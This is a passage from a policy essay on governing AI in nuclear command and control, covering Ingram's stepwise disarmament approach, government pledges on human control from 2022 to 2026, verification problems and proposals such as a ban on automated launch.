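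Part of that rise probably came from people who had rejected the larger strike and were now considering the smaller one for the first time. A fairer comparison is with the 31.6 per cent who backed the smaller strike when it was the only option, which leaves an increase of about eight points. That is still a substantial effect from adding an option that almost nobody wanted. Decision support software might one day help choose which options a president sees together.

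The survey involved members of the public and no AI, so it supports the claim about human judgement better than the claim that AI will make that judgement worse. It is also evidence against the idea that correcting the facts would be enough, because participants had explicit casualty estimates. AI Frontiers may well be right that leaders will refuse to give up the launch decision, but the survey participants and the commanders who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship also kept their decisions.

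## Restraint among nuclear-armed states, from the Stepping Stones Approach to the pledges of 2026

Ingram's remedies deal with nuclear weapons in general, and he was working on them before governments began making promises about AI. The main one is the Stepping Stones Approach, which he developed with the Swedish government while he was at BASIC. It became the basis of the Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament, a group of 16 countries that have no nuclear weapons of their own and want to revive the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

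Most members of that treaty promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five that already had them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise in return to negotiate towards disarmament. On the 2023 panel with Gower and Lewis, Ingram called the treaty the cornerstone of the system. He said it combines serious long-term commitments with some acceptance of how things are now, and that the hard part is getting from the present situation to fulfilling those commitments.

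The Stepping Stones Approach is meant to identify measures that a nuclear-armed government could take today without giving up its weapons, in the hope that each will make the next easier. One of Ingram's examples was the negative security assurance, a promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none. This promise requires little of the nuclear-armed state and gives the other country one more reason to stay non-nuclear. Ingram said that diplomats had repeatedly laid out many such measures at treaty meetings, but governments had not carried them out.

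He said his project had partly succeeded in raising the issues and had "zero success" in getting anything implemented, but he remained hopeful. Conditions have worsened since then. In 2023, Gower described New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, as the only arms control treaty left, and it has now expired. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, mostly blame Russia.

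Lewis said on the panel that people tend to plan in sequences, expecting one action to lead to the next, but that in a complex system a large action may achieve very little and a small one a great deal. She was speaking generally and not criticising Ingram, but her point applies here. A modest step might be worth more than it seems, or it might lead nowhere.

### What leaders know about nuclear war

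Ingram also wants decision-makers to learn what nuclear war would do. In February 2023 he published a survey of British and American awareness of nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. According to the summary in the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'Paul Ingram'*, he concluded that awareness was too low given the risks, and that even brief exposure to recent data deepened people's doubts about nuclear retaliation.

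This fits poorly with the Iran experiment that Slovic and Lin describe, in which a much higher death toll barely reduced support for a strike. Respondents may have reacted differently because nuclear winter would also affect them, while the deaths in the Iran scenario were far away. Neither study surveyed ministers or generals. A supporter of deterrence could object that if voters turn against retaliation, an adversary may stop expecting it.

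Ingram would like to see less reliance on that belief in any case. According to the European Leadership Network's summary of their May 2024 commentary, he and Ward Wilson argued that governments were increasing their reliance on nuclear deterrence just as confidence in its stability was reaching a new low, and called for reversing the slide into an arms race. A year earlier, he had told the panel's audience that deterrence rests on an assumption of universal self-interest, which he thought society should question. Gower disagreed about the near term, saying that nuclear weapons will probably be around for at least another generation, so deterring their first use remains critical.

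### The pledges, 2022 to 2026

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The retired American general Jack Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the joint paper does not mention AI. Yet its wording is broader than that of most later pledges because, like Strategic Command's promise, it includes "informing" decisions.

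The US State Department put similar language into the draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI, then dropped it when seeking other countries' support. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), it did so because officials from countries without nuclear weapons worried that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate. Ingram is not on record as raising this objection, but it is a natural one for anybody who thinks deterrence itself is the problem.

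In December 2023 a House of Lords committee proposed a much stricter rule, that Britain should lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. In UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), members accepted that AI could make these systems more effective, but feared that it would encourage arms races and shorten the time for decisions. They also worried that attackers could hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and that users could mistake statistical correlations for facts.

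In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers did not say whether they would seek a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. They made the promise of human political control that Luke Pollard repeated in 2026, and said they were encouraging other nuclear states to do the same. In the same document, they rejected the committee's definition of autonomous weapons, partly because they expected adversaries to use legal rules to restrain Britain while ignoring the rules themselves. The same worry may explain why they did not take a position on the ban.

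In May 2024 the US State Department official Paul Dean invited China and Russia to make the same commitment, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That September the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan were among the countries that endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI, which included human control and involvement in nuclear decisions.

China joined in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, see a similarity to the 2022 paper, but the Lima statement is narrower because it covers the decision and omits the actions that inform it. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, likewise distinguishes a promise about the decision from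 any limit on AI inside the command system.

After Britain's change of government in July 2024, Lord Coaker repeated the previous government's 2024 wording almost exactly in a February 2025 answer to a peer. The peer had also asked who was working on AI in nuclear command systems. Coaker replied only that research into the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way, according to Parallel Parliament.

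The next agreements came in 2026, when the United States and China held talks that the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described in advance as their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two countries agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither announcement, as quoted, mentions nuclear weapons.

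Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said the agreement was that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule about any military decision is much broader than one about major operations, and Bessent did not say which the leaders had accepted.

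Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Udinmwen writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Until one of them does, it is safer to treat Bessent's words as an official's account of a conversation than as binding terms.

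### Russia's position

According to Su and colleagues, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official positions on AI in nuclear weapons as of October 2025. The best indication of Russia's view comes from Sergei Karakaev, who commands its land-based strategic missiles. In December 2024 he told a military newspaper that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not yet fully studied even the AI tools they were introducing for routine work.

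This is reassuring about the near future, but the word "currently" means the position could change later. In talks on autonomous conventional weapons, Russia has also called it inappropriate to discuss forms and degrees of human involvement.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it would monitor for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, pass launch authority to a junior official. Because a person still made the final decision, a country could run a system like Perimeter and truthfully say that a human was in control.

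### What the wording leaves open

| Pledge | Governments | What it covers | Early warning and decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty paper, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Probably included, but with no list of actions |
| British formula, 2024 to 2026 | Britain | Political control of the weapons | Left open |
| Blueprint, September 2024 | United States, Britain, France, Pakistan and others | Nuclear decision-making | Not spelled out |
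| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Left open |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | United States, China | Talks and an incident channel | No limits |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, as Bessent described it | United States, China | Military decisions, or major operations | Unclear |

Suppose a machine-learning model mistakes a cluster of satellite readings for a missile attack, and a second program ranks a large retaliatory strike first among the president's options. The president has four minutes, reads the top line and orders the strike. That order would be consistent with the Lima promise, because a human made the decision. It would meet the standard in the 2022 paper only if an officer who glanced at the model's output had exercised "control and involvement", and the three governments have never published a test for that.

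Even the Lords' ban would leave some of the danger in place. Shanahan worries about AI outside the nuclear command system, in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons, because its output may shape what leaders believe without their knowing AI was involved. The chatbot report on the Chinese cargo ship is an example. Shanahan would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would not make the assessments correct, but officials would know which claims to check first.

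Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command system. A year later Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), described the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to do so. They may disagree partly about what counts as "directly", since neither sets a boundary between the command system and the tools that feed it.

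### Could governments enforce a stricter rule?

Satellites that can photograph missile silos cannot show what software runs in a command bunker. A government would have to let inspectors read its code to prove that it had kept AI out of its command systems, and an enemy who read the code might find a weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz consider even a ban limited to automated launch extremely hard to verify, and perhaps impossible. The inspectors' findings would also be out of date after the next software update. Britain is unlikely to show its nuclear command arrangements to Russian inspectors, since it will not describe them to its own Parliament.

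A total ban would also require some governments to give up AI they badly want. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI. Better software might correctly identify a conventional missile too quickly for a person to do the same, so a total ban could make a crisis like this more dangerous.

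Schwartz and Horowitz add another motive for automation: it might make nuclear threats work better. Threatening a country that can retaliate is often unconvincing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. If a computer will fire automatically once troops cross a line, the threat no longer depends on leaders' willingness to carry it out.

To test this, they surveyed more than 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens at least one nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people controlled the launch, while others read that an automated system would attack if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

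Automation made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. MPs became nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer.

The nine-point gap among MPs could easily be due to chance. If the researchers divided the MPs evenly, each group had only a little over 50 members, so nine points represents about five people. The result for the public is more reliable, but participants had to accept that the automated system existed. A real government would first have to convince its enemy that the system existed, and that government would have good reason to bluff.

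If leaders can switch the system off, their fear of retaliation matters again and the threat loses much of its force. But a system they cannot switch off could start a war by accident, because nobody could stop it after a false alarm.

Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding multilateral ban on automated launch, which signatories would also write into domestic law. They accept that a government could cheat, but think a public promise would give it more to lose by cheating. Their experiment suggests that the ban may be easier to police in one respect than they acknowledge. An automated threat works only if the enemy hears about it, so a government that used one for blackmail would have to reveal its violation. If the treaty banned the threat as well as the system, even a bluff would violate it. A secret system built only for retaliation would still be very hard to find.

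They also recommend stronger second-strike forces, so that fewer countries feel a need to automate. They differ from Ingram on this, who wants to reverse the arms race and doubts that Britain's next submarines will stay hidden.

### Narrower rules

SIPRI's researchers share the Lords' concern but doubt that governments would accept a complete ban. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025) calls for discussions that go beyond "human in the loop", settle how much human control each task needs, and set red lines for the type and extent of AI. The later SIPRI report suggests rules about behaviour, modelled partly on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea. A comparable agreement today might restrict how AI-guided underwater drones behave near another country's missile submarines.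 Navies could sometimes observe a breach without seeing any code, though less reliably underwater than on the surface.

Herbert Lin, Slovic's co-author, assumes that governments will adopt some AI and need help doing it sensibly. The first of five principles in his *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command and control. This is a more practical guide than a ban for officials choosing software, but it does not tell them which software to refuse.

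Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control and to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, which make speed so important. If a president did not have to decide before enemy warheads landed, officers would have more time to find a mistake, whether it came from a person, an old radar or a new AI model. Governments with vulnerable silos would resist, but the change would be small for Britain.

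There is no public record of Ingram endorsing any of these rules or proposing one of his own for AI. The closest connection is through the Stockholm Initiative, whose member governments submitted a paper on emerging technologies to a treaty meeting in April 2025. They listed design flaws, biased data, misuse and unpredictable interaction with regional conflicts among the dangers of AI. The paper gives the governments' views and is not evidence of Ingram's.

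Ingram's stepwise method might work for AI as follows, though this sequence is not his. Russia and the other nuclear-armed states could each begin by adopting the Lima sentence. Moscow would give up little by doing so while its own missile commander considers replacing humans impractical. Each government could then require its analysts to mark where AI had contributed to a warning or a briefing, as Shanahan suggests. This would require no foreign inspectors, because a country benefits from knowing the source of its own information even if its rivals do not do the same.

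The United States and China could next use their new incident channel to tell each other when an AI error has caused military forces to move, starting with conventional cases like the cargo ship. A binding ban on automated launch would come last, because governments would have to trust promises they can only partly check.
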